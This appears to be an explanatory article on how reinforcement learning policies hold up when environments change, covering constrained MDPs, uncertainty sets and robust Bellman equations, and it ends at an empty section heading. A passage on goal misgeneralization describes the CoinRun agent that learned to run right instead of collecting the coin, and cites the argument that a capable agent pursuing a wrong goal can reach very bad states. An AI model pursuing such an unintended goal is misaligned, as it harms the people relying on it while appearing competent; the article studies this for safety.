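# Robustness of reinforcement learning policies to changed environments, and what it means for safety in deployment

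## Policies, environments and what safety means here

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent tries actions, receives a number after each one (the reward), and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Training produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing the next action from what the agent observes. Today the policy is usually a neural network. Engineers have trained policies to play games, control robots, drive cars and improve the answers of language models. They often train a policy in a simulator, where a crash does no damage, rather than in the environment where it will work. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) describes the risk that a policy which meets its safety limit in simulation will break that limit in production.

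Robustness loosely means that a policy keeps working when its environment changes. This differs from staying safe, as the way researchers specify a task shows.

### The decision process

A Markov decision process is the standard description of a task such as driving a wheeled robot across a warehouse to a charging dock. It has five parts. The states are the situations the robot can be in, including its position, its speed and where the shelves stand. The actions are the commands it can send to its motors. The dynamics give the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. For example, braking hard at walking pace on dry concrete almost always stops the robot within a short distance. The reward might be 1 for reaching the dock and 0 at every other step. The discount factor, γ, is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state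 is assumed to depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

A policy π assigns to each state a probability for each action. Run it, and it produces a sequence of rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, whose discounted sum is the return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ at 0.99, a robot that reaches the dock on its fiftieth step has a return of about 0.61, and one that takes a hundred steps has about 0.37. The best policy is therefore a fast one, although the reward has no term for speed. The value of a state is the expected return from starting there and following a given policy, so it depends on both the policy and the dynamics.

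Real robots rarely have direct access to the state. They rely on camera images or distance readings, which may be noisy or wrong. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the observation mechanism as a separate part of the interaction that can change while the dynamics stay the same.

### How one error leads to others

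A policy's mistakes affect what it observes next, whereas an image classifier's mistakes have no influence on which photograph comes next. If the robot takes a corner slightly too wide, it ends up closer to the shelves than it ever was in training. Its camera then shows an unfamiliar view, so its next action is more likely to be wrong as well.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the expected number of mistakes made by a policy that copies an expert's recorded actions. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε per step on the states the expert visited, and the task lasts T steps. If errors did not affect later steps, the expected number would be Tε. But a single error can take the policy into states missing from the expert's recordings, where it may err at every remaining step. Summing these possible mistakes over every step at which the first error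 could occur gives a bound of T²ε. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the expected number of mistakes would be 0.1 without this compounding and can be as high as 10 with it.

Quadratic growth does occur in some problems, but it can be avoided. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, let the learned policy act, asked the expert what it should have done in the states it reached, added those answers to the training data and trained again. A policy with error rate ε on the states it visits itself incurs an extra cost of at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. But u can be as large as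 T when the expert cannot recover from a single mistake, and the bound is then again quadratic in T.

Imitation errors can be much worse in continuous control. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that smooth, deterministic imitators can make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations remove the problem. In their experiments, some of the more elaborate policies now common in robotics also removed it.

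Language models show something similar when they work through long tasks. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models kept going for longer when the experimenters showed them fewer past turns, and therefore fewer of their own mistakes. Asking the model to check itself did not fully remove the effect. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which reviews this work, the effect also occurs in larger models but disappears when a model reasons at length before it answers.

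A policy that learns by interaction has an advantage over a plain imitator because it practises on the states its own actions lead to, and so learns to correct many of its own mistakes. But it learns this in the nominal model, the environment as the engineers assumed or simulated it. On a slippery floor, the same commands take the robot to different places, and so into states it never practised on. The quantity u may change as well, since on wet concrete the robot may hit a shelf after a skid that it could have corrected on dry concrete.

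### Putting a limit on harm

A designer can try to handle safety through the reward alone, for example by subtracting 100 for every collision. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an agent may still choose to collide if it expects to earn more elsewhere, or if the designer scaled the penalty badly. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier proof that, in the standard setting, a large enough penalty has the same best policies as a strict prohibition. In practice, though, someone has to know how large the penalty must be, and training has to find that best policy.

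The usual alternative is the constrained Markov decision process, which keeps harm in a separate account. It adds a cost, for instance 1 for every collision, and a budget d. Write J(π, p) for the expected return of policy π under dynamics p, and C(π, p) for its expected total cost, which many authors discount in the same way as reward. The task is then to

maximize J(π, p) subject to C(π, p) ≤ d.

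This safeguard is weaker than it looks because the limit, d, applies to an average. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of a reactor that must stay below a maximum temperature. The formulation keeps the expected cost over many episodes under the threshold, but it does not forbid any single violation. If d is 0.1 collisions per trip, a robot that bumps a shelf once every ten trips complies, and so does one that drives 99 trips without a collision and crashes into ten shelves on the hundredth.

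One can instead limit the cost of the worst episodes. Conditional value at risk is the expected cost in the worst fraction of episodes, and for the worst one per cent it is 1 for the first robot and 10 for the second. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, trained navigation policies under a limit of this kind and compared them with six others. The policy with the lowest average cost (1.17, against 1.52 for theirs) collided in 4.0 per cent of runs, and theirs in 1.7 per cent. The reported spreads are wide, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but a low average cost did not guarantee the fewest collisions.

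Massiani and colleagues define safety even more strictly, calling a policy safe if it never enters a set of failure states. They also ask from which states this is possible. A robot half a metre from a wall and moving too fast to stop has not hit anything yet, but no policy can prevent the collision.

### One environment at a time

Both J and C depend on the dynamics p. If a policy achieves a high return and stays within its budget in one environment, that does not by itself show that it will do either in another.

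A change in friction can abruptly make a learned policy unsafe. Suppose a robot has learned to drive at two metres per second and to brake half a metre from an obstacle. With a friction coefficient of 0.6, it stops in about 34 centimetres. On a wet floor with a coefficient of 0.2, it needs about a metre. The network, its weights and the command it sends are unchanged, but the expected number of collisions rises from nearly zero to one for every obstacle it has to brake for. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) makes the more general point that algorithms that train under cost limits are designed to satisfy those limits in a fixed environment and do not address a change in the dynamics at deployment.

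There is reason to expect trouble even from small changes. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, consider problems in which some unsafe policy would earn more than the best safe one, as is true of most problems where a limit is worth having. They prove that the best safe policy then uses its whole cost budget. It drives as close to the shelves as the budget permits, because keeping farther away takes more time. This leaves no margin, so any change that raises the expected cost puts the policy over the limit. The result concerns the mathematical optimum, and a trained network may land somewhat to either side of the limit, but training pushes it towards the limit.

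### Three ways to fail after a change

A policy can become incompetent when its environment changes. The warehouse robot learned on smooth concrete. On thick carpet its wheels respond differently, so it overcorrects, turns in circles and never reaches the dock. Its return drops sharply, and the failure is obvious to anyone watching.

A policy can also stay competent and break a safety limit. Kwon and colleagues trained policies with eight safe-learning algorithms to recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated people with diabetes. Sensitivity to insulin differs from person to person and the policy does not observe it, so a dose that brings one patient into the healthy range can push another dangerously low. Policies that met their limits on the training patients frequently violated them on new ones. Glucose control often got worse too, so competence did not always hold while safety failed.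 Liu and colleagues give a clearer example. They made small changes to a policy's observations, chosen to raise its reward, and the policy kept up its reward while it broke its cost limit. A rising return can be a sign of danger because any policy that gets more reward than the best safe policy must be unsafe.

A policy can also stay competent but pursue the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters put it elsewhere, the agent still skilfully reached the end but often skipped the coin. It had learned to go right, which in training had always led to the coin.

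Langosco and colleagues suggest that pursuing the wrong goal might be more dangerous than incompetence, since an incompetent agent causes only accidents, while a capable one can use its skill to reach very bad states. Their argument is stronger the more an agent is able to do. A CoinRun agent with the wrong goal only misses a coin, which is less harmful than an incompetent self-driving lorry. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with an internal model of its environment and a biased estimate of the reward. Training that improves its model of the environment makes the agent less clumsy in new conditions, but also better at pursuing the wrong goal.

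### What "robustness" usually covers

Massiani and colleagues call "robustness" a heavily overloaded term. They use it to mean that safety constraints still hold after a change, whereas earlier work on the same technique used it to mean that the return holds up. The earlier usage is the common one. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, defines robust reinforcement learning as the search for the policy with the highest expected return under the worst perturbation. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which gathers 17 algorithms into one library, starts from the same objective and adds a cost budget only for tasks with a safety constraint. Only two of the robust methods it lists, RAMU and SPiDR, are designed to stay within such a budget when the dynamics change. Liu and colleagues complained in 2022 that this problem was neglected, and Kwon and colleagues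 found in 2026 that this was still largely true.

In most papers, saying that a policy is robust means that it will remain competent when the environment changes. The claim covers safety limits only to the extent that the reward penalizes breaking them. Rewards do this unreliably, which is the reason for using a separate cost function.

A robustness method can catch a wrong goal only if the uncertainty set, the collection of environments in which the policy has to perform, includes environments where pursuing that goal earns a low return. The agent that skips the coin gets a low return, so a method that required a high return wherever the coin might lie would catch it. The game levels in CoinRun varied a great deal, and came from a benchmark built to encourage general skills, but the coin was always in the same place. Similarly, if simulated warehouses differ in friction, load and sensor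 noise but all have the dock at the end of the same aisle, a robot that has only learned to drive to the end of that aisle will pass.

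## Stating which changes a policy must withstand

Work on a robust policy starts with a list of the changes it should withstand, and any later claim that the policy is robust applies only to those changes. For the warehouse robot, the list might include friction coefficients from 0.2 to 0.6, loads of up to 40 kilograms and distance readings that are wrong by up to five centimetres.

### What can change, and when

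Wibowo and colleagues build their taxonomy from a single step of interaction, with state s, observation o, action a, next state s′ and reward r. The probability of the whole step is a product of five factors:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

A separate mechanism produces each factor, and each mechanism can change while the others stay the same.

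The factor p(s) describes the initial state, since the dynamics determine the states that follow. The initial state includes whatever stays fixed for an episode, such as the layout of the scene. Moving the dock to another aisle changes p(s), as did moving the coin in CoinRun. A dirty lens changes the observation mechanism, a wet floor changes the dynamics, and a new rule for awarding points changes the reward. The factor p(a | s, o) depends partly on how the trained network runs on its hardware. If an engineer rounds the network's numbers so that it fits on a cheaper onboard computer, the network may select different actions even without retraining.

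Wibowo and colleagues do not count ordinary learning as a shift, although it also changes what an agent does. They also exclude movement that follows a fixed rule. Forklifts that always drive the same rounds are part of the environment, and a shift occurs only when the rule they follow changes.

The taxonomy also records when the change happens. The environment may change between training and deployment, as when a robot trained on dry concrete has to work on a wet warehouse floor. It may also change while the agent is operating and still learning, or at both times.

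Observations alone may not reveal a change. Suppose the robot starts in the left-hand aisle on 70 per cent of trips and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts there on only 30 per cent of trips, and a fault mirrors the image. Two components have changed, but the first picture still shows the left-hand aisle on 70 per cent of trips. The fault may show only when the robot moves and the picture shifts the wrong way.

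Other researchers classify the changes differently. Wibowo and colleagues treat motor noise as a change in dynamics, because the action a is the command before the noise enters. Chen and colleagues put motor noise in its own category and add others for delays and for changes in the appearance or meaning of a scene. They also list the cost signal alongside the reward, which matters for safety. If the warehouse starts to store glass, a bump that used to do no damage becomes serious, even though the robot, the floor and the reward have not changed.

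### One change at a time in a small grid

Wibowo and colleagues tested how much it matters which component changes. They trained agents to reach a goal on a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles, using three standard learning algorithms. DQN learns from stored past experience, while A2C and PPO learn from experience that the current policy has just collected. After 250 of 400 episodes, they changed one component and let learning continue. The table gives the average success rate over five runs, shortly before the change and at the end.

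| Component changed | What the experimenters did | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | Success rate before the change | 96% | 81% | 73% |
| Initial state | Started the agent on the right side instead of the bottom | 48% | 81% | 62% |
| Observation | Shifted the agent's view by one cell in both directions | 61% | 65% | 90% |
| Policy implementation | Rounded the network's outputs to fixed steps | 77% | 78% | 83% |
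| Dynamics | Made the obstacles move one cell per step | 91% | 44% | 40% |
| Reward | Raised the penalty per step a thousandfold, cut the goal reward and obstacle penalty to a tenth | 68% | 61% | 62% |

DQN recovered almost completely when the obstacles began to move, and PPO did not. With the shifted camera view, PPO ended well ahead of DQN. Someone who had tested only one of these changes would have picked the algorithm that did worse under the other. Wibowo and colleagues conclude that strong performance under one change does not establish robustness to another, and that a claim of robustness should name the components and changes tested.

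The experiment is small. Results varied a lot between runs, and several of the gaps between algorithms are within that variation. The rows are also hard to compare, because nobody can say how many cells of camera offset are as severe as a moving obstacle. And since the agents kept learning, the figures measure recovery. A real robot that needed 150 trips to recover could hit something during any of them. But Wibowo and colleagues found the same unevenness in published benchmarks that tested policies without further learning, so the conclusion does not depend only on the grid experiment.

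### Random, parametric and adversarial changes

After the engineer chooses a component, someone has to decide how to vary it. Chen and colleagues distinguish several ways of doing this. The tester can draw a random perturbation from a specified distribution, or set a parametric one to a fixed value, such as gravity at 1.2 times normal. An adversarial perturbation comes from an algorithm that uses the current state to compute the change, within some bound, that will harm the policy most. Any of these can also vary over time, for example as a slow ramp or an occasional push.

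Even for random perturbations, it matters how often the value changes. In the software of Chen and colleagues, noise on a signal changes at every step, a sensor bias stays the same for a whole episode, and the physical parameters change at each reset. A robot might have a distance sensor with a typical error of five centimetres. Averaging 25 readings reduces the error to about one centimetre if it is independent at each reading, but does not reduce it at all if it is a bias that lasts the whole trip. An adversary limited to the same five-centimetre error could make the shelf look farther away just as the robot has to brake, and leave the readings correct the rest of the time.

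These choices support different claims. Random tests estimate how often the policy will fail, if the distribution resembles the one in deployment. Parametric tests show what happens at the chosen values, but not at combinations of them. An adversarial bound is useful even when nobody is attacking the robot, because it doesn't require knowing how likely each error is. A policy that withstands the worst error within the bound withstands all of them. But a search for the worst error may miss it, so finding no failure is weaker evidence than a proof.

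### Sets of environments around the nominal model

A range for friction works if the engineer knows that friction is what will change. Often the engineer does not. The alternative is to leave the cause open and admit any dynamics that are close enough to the nominal model. Write P₀ for the nominal distribution over next states after a given state and action, and D for some measure of distance between distributions. The uncertainty set contains every distribution P with

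D(P, P₀) ≤ ρ,

where ρ is the radius. Xu, Panaganti and Kalathil (2023), in *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, define sets of this kind with four distances:

- Total variation: ½ Σ |P(s′) − P₀(s′)|. This is the largest difference between the two models in the probability of any event.
- Kullback–Leibler: Σ P(s′) log [P(s′) / P₀(s′)]. It depends on the ratio of the two probabilities.
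- Chi-squared: Σ [P(s′) − P₀(s′)]² / P₀(s′). Dividing by P₀ makes changes to rare outcomes count heavily.
- Wasserstein: the least Σ ν(x, y) d(x, y) over all plans ν for moving probability from P₀ to P, where d(x, y) is the distance between two states. Xu and colleagues also allow powers of d.

For example, in the nominal model, the braking robot stops where it should with probability 0.95 and slides 10 centimetres too far with probability 0.05. The model gives zero probability to a 20-centimetre slide, which would hit the shelf. On one changed floor, the 10-centimetre slide has probability 0.10 and the robot still never hits the shelf. On another, the 10-centimetre slide stays at 0.05, but the robot hits the shelf with probability 0.05.

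| Distance from the nominal model | More short slides | New collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.021 | infinite |
| Chi-squared | 0.053 | infinite |
| Wasserstein | 0.5 cm | 1 cm |

The floor with collisions lies outside every Kullback–Leibler or chi-squared set, however large the radius, because both formulas divide by a probability of zero. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general distinction that total variation and Wasserstein sets can move probability to outcomes that have zero probability under the nominal model, while Kullback–Leibler sets cannot. In *Robust Actor-Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty* (2026), the worst-case formulas for Kullback–Leibler and chi-squared sets average over next states drawn from the nominal model, so a disaster that never occurs in the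 simulator does not affect the result.

This limitation is serious for safety and easy to overlook. Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2024), in *Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Adversarial Auxiliary Model*, call the Kullback–Leibler set a common choice when the true set is unknown, but that is also when the simulator may have left something out. If no simulated person ever steps into the aisle, that event is missing from every environment in the set, and a policy can be robust over the whole set without ever having had to stop for a person.

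Knowing which distance is used does not always tell you whether the changed model can include outcomes that the nominal model excludes. *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2021) uses sets based on the sum of absolute differences, which is twice the total variation, but adds a rule that the changed model may not give probability to any outcome the nominal model excludes. Even without that rule, probability can only move to states that exist in the model, so no choice of distance can add people if the state has no entry for them.

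Total variation has the opposite fault because it ignores how far probability moves. It allows a robot in the middle of an empty aisle to jump, with probability ρ, into a shelf at the far end of the building. The Wasserstein distance counts such a jump as a large change, but only if the engineer has chosen a sensible d.

### Disturbing the action instead

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, objected that the theory of robust decision processes left it unclear where uncertainty sets should come from. They proposed to disturb the agent's actions instead, with a single number α to set the strength. They defined two models:

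- With probability α, an adversary takes over for the step and executes an action of its own choosing. With probability 1 − α, the agent's action goes through unchanged.
- At every step, the environment receives the mixture (1 − α)a + αā, where a is the agent's action and ā is the adversary's.

Tessler and colleagues associate the occasional takeover with sudden events such as a push, and the constant mixture with lasting changes such as a heavier robot, whose extra weight acts like a force against the motors. For example, if −1 is full braking, +1 is full throttle and α is 0.1, about one braking command in ten becomes full throttle under the takeover model. Under the mixture model, every full-braking command becomes 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.8.

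Under the mixture model, a physical change corresponds roughly to a value of α. The robot in the earlier example stopped in 34 centimetres on dry concrete. If braking force is proportional to the command, 80 per cent of it stops the robot in about 43 centimetres, still short of an obstacle half a metre away. The wet floor cut braking to a third, which corresponds to an α of about 0.33. The largest value Tessler and colleagues tried was 0.2, so a policy that was safe against every mixture at that strength could still hit the shelf on the wet floor.

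Both models avoid some of the absurdities of a total variation set because the adversary can only do what the robot's own motors could do. It can imitate a failed brake but not a falling shelf. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) notes that the two kinds of set are closely related, and an adversary that takes over with probability α shifts the distribution of next states by at most α in total variation. Tessler and colleagues prove that the takeover model is a special case of a robust decision process with its own implied set of environments, and acknowledge that it cannot represent every kind of worst case.

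They chose α by trial. On a simulated hopping robot, the takeover model worked best with α between 0.1 and 0.15, judged by performance at body masses not used in training. With α at 0.1, policies trained in either way did better than ordinary training on most of the simulated robots, even when nothing disturbed them. But training against too large a set of changes can also hurt performance. On a pole-balancing task, training with takeovers did worse than ordinary training, possibly because the adversary was strong enough to stop the agent from learning to balance at all.

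### How large the set should be

Physical tolerances are the most direct guide. The site manager knows the heaviest load, and the wheel supplier can state how much the diameter varies. Published test ranges are a poor substitute. Chen and colleagues vary the gravity, body shape and motor strength of their simulated walking robots by 10 to 40 per cent either way. This is a good way to find where a policy fails, but gravity in a warehouse is practically constant, and a motor there may well lose more than 40 per cent of its strength.

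Measurements on the real machine are better where they exist. For a robot policy that takes camera images and written instructions as input, Chen and colleagues marked the operating point they had measured on the real platform for each of eight kinds of change. A reader can then see whether performance drops at a level the robot will meet. Wibowo and colleagues describe a method called NPDR that uses runs on a real pendulum to update the simulator's estimates of the pendulum's physical parameters between rounds of training.

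The radius ρ of a set around a nominal model is harder to choose, because designers can't look up the Kullback–Leibler distance between the dynamics on two floors. Xu and colleagues leave the choice to the designer. Their algorithm takes ρ as an input and uses samples only to estimate the nominal model at the centre of the set, so more samples improve that estimate but don't change ρ.

Other researchers derive the radius from the samples. They estimate the next-state probabilities from data and make the set just large enough to contain the true ones with high confidence. The usual tool is a bound by Weissman and colleagues, which *Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2019) restates. Let p be the true distribution over S possible next states, and p̂ the observed frequencies in n independent draws from p. Then

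Pr(‖p̂ − p‖₁ ≥ ε) ≤ (2^S − 2) exp(−nε²/2),

where ‖p̂ − p‖₁, the L1 distance, is the sum of the absolute differences. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019) gives a short proof of a bound of this kind. The L1 distance is twice the largest amount by which p̂ overstates the probability of any group of outcomes. There are 2^S groups, and two of them, the empty one and the full one, can never be wrong. For each of the others, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an observed frequency, limits the chance of an overstatement of ε/2 to exp(−nε²/2). Adding up these chances gives the result.

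Suppose that braking has five possible next states, that the engineers have recorded 1,000 attempts, and that they want 95 per cent confidence. They set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for ε:

ε = √(2 ln(30/0.05) / 1000) = √(2 × 6.397 / 1000) ≈ 0.113

In total variation, the radius is half of that, about 0.057.

This covers one action in one state. To be 95 per cent confident about 10,000 state-action pairs at once, the engineers have to divide the 0.05 among them, which raises ε to about 0.177, and they need 1,000 samples for every pair. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) builds its sets this way and gives any action the agent has never tried a radius of 2, the largest possible L1 distance, so the set excludes nothing. The radius also grows with the number of next states. With 50 of them instead of five, ε would be about 0.27 even for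 a single pair.

The bound is crude for rare outcomes, which are often the ones that matter for safety. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) points out that no single probability in the set can differ from its estimate by more than ε/2. In the example, a collision that never happened in 1,000 attempts may therefore still have a probability of up to 5.7 per cent. If the worst case can recur at every step, as these sets usually allow, a 50-step trip ends in a collision about 95 per cent of the time. The same paper uses exact confidence intervals for some of its sets, and an interval of that type for the collision alone puts its probability below 0.4 per cent.

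### What the data cannot cover

The Weissman bound assumes that all n draws come from the same distribution p, and it limits how far the estimate may be from p. If the engineers recorded their 1,000 attempts on dry concrete, the set contains the robot's true behaviour on dry concrete with 95 per cent confidence. It does not account for the floor getting wet afterwards. If the robot slides too far in 5 per cent of attempts on the dry floor and in 60 per cent on the wet one, the two distributions differ by 0.55 in total variation, almost ten times the set's radius.

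Collecting more data on the dry floor makes this worse. With 100,000 attempts, the radius shrinks to about 0.006, leaving the wet floor even further outside the set. A policy that is robust over such a set is protected against its engineers' sampling error, but against a change in the world only if that change happens to be smaller than the error.

An engineer can enlarge the radius to allow for later change. If deployment moves the true distribution by at most τ in L1 distance, the new distribution lies within ε + τ of the estimate. But the dry-floor data contain no information about τ, which has to come from tolerances, trials on wet floors or judgement. For the wet floor τ is 1.1, so the total radius would be about 1.2 out of a possible 2. A set that wide also includes floors on which more than half of all braking attempts end in a collision, and the best policy against it may be to stand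 still. For a change this large and foreseeable, it makes more sense to go back to the list and give friction its own range.

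## Computing a policy for the worst case

An uncertainty set U gives engineers a way to score a policy. The score is its worst-case return, the lowest expected return it gets in any environment in U. The best robust policy has the highest score, so the task is to find

max over π of min over p in U of J(π, p).

One can think of this as a game in which the engineer chooses a policy and an imaginary opponent, called nature, then chooses the dynamics in U that are worst for that policy. Researchers call a decision process with an uncertainty set a robust Markov decision process. If the real environment lies in U, the policy's expected return there is at least its score.

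Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, worked out how to solve the game at about the same time. They were mainly worried about estimation error. Engineers usually estimate transition probabilities from limited data and then compute the best policy as if the estimates were exact, but that policy can do badly if the estimates are slightly off.

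### The robust Bellman equation

In an ordinary decision process, the value V(s) of a state under the best policy satisfies the Bellman equation. It equals the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the next state, for whichever action makes that sum largest. The robust version inserts a minimum:

V(s) = max over a of min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here U(s, a) contains the next-state distributions that nature may use after action a in state s.

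To solve the equation, one starts with any guess for V, such as zero everywhere, and computes the right-hand side for every state. The results become the new V, and the process repeats. Iyengar proved that this converges because the right-hand side is a contraction, meaning it brings any two guesses closer together.

Let V and W be two guesses that differ by at most d in any state, and write LV and LW for the right-hand sides they produce. Take a state where LW is larger, and let a be the action that attains the maximum in LW. Let P be nature's worst distribution for a under V. Nature could also choose P under W, so LW is at most the expected value of r + γW under P. LV is at least the expected value of r + γV under P, because a is one of the actions it maximizes over. Subtracting these bounds cancels the rewards, so LW − LV is at most γ times the expected value of W − V under P, which is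 at most γd.

So every sweep multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, and there is exactly one solution. With γ at 0.99, about 460 sweeps reduce the error by a factor of 100.

The distributions that nature chooses for each state and action at the final V together define one ordinary environment, p*. The robust equation is then the Bellman equation for p*, so the robust policy is the best policy for p*, and its score is the return it earns there. Nilim and El Ghaoui express this as a duality, meaning that the outcome of the game does not depend on whether the policy or nature moves first. This environment also suggests why robust policies are cautious, since it may be much harsher than any floor the robot will drive on.

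### Finding nature's best move

Each sweep has to solve nature's problem once for every state and action. With a thousand possible next states, this looks like a search over a thousand probabilities. For a Kullback–Leibler set of radius ρ, Iyengar reduces it to a search over a single number λ:

lowest expected V = max over λ ≥ 0 of { −λ log Σ P₀(s′) exp(−V(s′)/λ) − λρ }

The number λ is the penalty, in expected value, for each unit of distance from the nominal model. At a given λ, nature's best distribution is proportional to P₀(s′) exp(−V(s′)/λ), which shifts probability from good outcomes to bad ones. A smaller λ makes this shift larger. An outcome with P₀ = 0 keeps probability zero at any λ.

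A bisection search finds the best λ quickly. According to Nilim and El Ghaoui, computing a robust policy then takes only a logarithmic factor longer than computing an ordinary one. Their result assumes a table with one entry per state, which engineers don't have for a robot that steers by camera images.

Total variation sets have a one-variable formula too. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, use a version that amounts to

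lowest expected V = max over η of { η − E₀[(η − V)₊] − ρ(η − min V)₊ },

where E₀ is the average under the nominal model and (x)₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The last term contains min V, the value of the worst state anywhere in the model, whether or not the action could lead there before the change.

### Two paths

A small example shows how much that term matters. The warehouse robot can take a short path along the edge of a loading bay or a long path around it. The short path gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.95 and −50 with probability 0.05, when the robot falls off the edge. The long path gives a reward of 6 with probability 0.99 and 0 with probability 0.01, when something blocks the way. In the nominal model, the expected reward is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7 for the short path and 0.99 × 6 = 5.94 for the long path, so a robot that maximizes expected reward under that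 model takes the short path.

Now suppose a probability of up to ρ can shift, but only between outcomes that are already possible on each path. On the short path, the worst shift turns successes into falls, which lowers the value by 60 per unit of probability, so the worst-case value is 7 − 60ρ. On the long path, successes can only turn into blockages, and the worst-case value is 5.94 − 6ρ. The long path has the higher worst-case value once ρ exceeds 1.06/54, or about 0.02.

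Suppose instead that nature can also make the long path end in a fall. The long path's worst case becomes 5.94 − 56ρ, which drops almost as fast with ρ as the short path's. The short path then stays better until ρ reaches 1.06/4, or about 0.27.

The same calculation for the other divergences gives these thresholds:

| What nature may do on each path | Radius above which the long path wins |
|---|---|
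| Total variation, existing outcomes only | 0.020 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.0033 |
| Chi-squared | 0.0072 |
| Total variation, with a fall possible on both paths | 0.265 |

The radii are in different units, but in each of the first three rows the robot switches from the short path to the long one when nature has added about two percentage points to the probability of a fall. With a Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.01, the one-variable formula gives a best λ of about 109 for the short path. Nature then raises the probability of a fall from 5 to 8.4 per cent, and the short path is worth 4.98, while the long path is still worth 5.84.

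So the choice of set determines which path counts as safe. The computation is correct in every row, but which row applies depends on whether a robot on the long path could really fall. If that path has a drop missing from the simulator, a policy computed with a Kullback–Leibler set will still take it at every radius above 0.0033.

In the fourth row, both paths have a worst case of about −8.9 when the long path overtakes the short one. If the robot could stay where it is and earn 0, it would do so from a radius of about 0.12, before that point.

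### Why nature gets to choose separately

The robust Bellman equation lets nature choose P separately for each state and action. Iyengar calls an uncertainty set "rectangular" if it permits this. Nature's choice of friction in one aisle doesn't limit its choice in the next, or in the same aisle when the robot comes back. Because these choices are independent, the problem can be split into one small minimization per state and action.

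Without it, the problem becomes much harder. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) showed that for general sets, computing the worst-case return of even a single fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm always does this in polynomial time. The best policy may also have to choose actions at random and remember what has happened. Memory helps because a skid in the first aisle is evidence about how slippery the floor is in the second.

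A milder form of the assumption, s-rectangularity, has nature choose separately for each state but lets its choices for different actions in that state depend on one another. Suppose exactly one of two aisles has a spill, and the robot earns 1 in a dry aisle and 0 in a wet one. If nature chooses separately for each action, it can wet whichever aisle the robot picks, so the worst case is 0. If nature must place a single spill before the robot tosses a coin to pick an aisle, the robot earns 0.5 on average. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* states the general rule that at least one optimal policy is deterministic if nature chooses separately for each state and action, whereas s-rectangular sets may require randomization.

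Rectangularity makes policies cautious because it allows combinations that no single cause could produce. Suppose one of the robot's wheels is worn, but nobody knows which. Turns in one direction take a second longer, and turns in the other take a second less. A route with five left turns and five right turns takes the same total time whichever wheel is worn. But a rectangular set that contains both possibilities allows the worn wheel to change from turn to turn, so the worst case adds ten seconds to the route. A policy computed for that worst case gives up performance to guard against a delay that no single worn wheel could cause.

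Iyengar proved that nature's freedom to change the floor between visits does not make this worse if the policy always acts the same way in the same state, because some fixed floor is then as bad for the policy as any changing one. He also remarked that such a policy is not optimal against an unknown but fixed floor, and that one that learns as it goes is better. With a rectangular set, learning cannot improve the worst-case score, because p* is itself a fixed environment and the robust policy is already the best one there. Learning helps on all the other floors, where a robot that notices it is on dry concrete can speed up.

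Another way to reduce the caution is to model the common cause. *Robust Markov Decision Processes: Beyond Rectangularity* makes the transition probabilities a linear function of underlying factors and puts the uncertainty on those factors. In the warehouse, the factors might be wheel wear and moisture, and a change in either would affect many states together. This avoids the general hardness result, but only if the engineer has found the right factors.

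### The same problem as risk and as regularization

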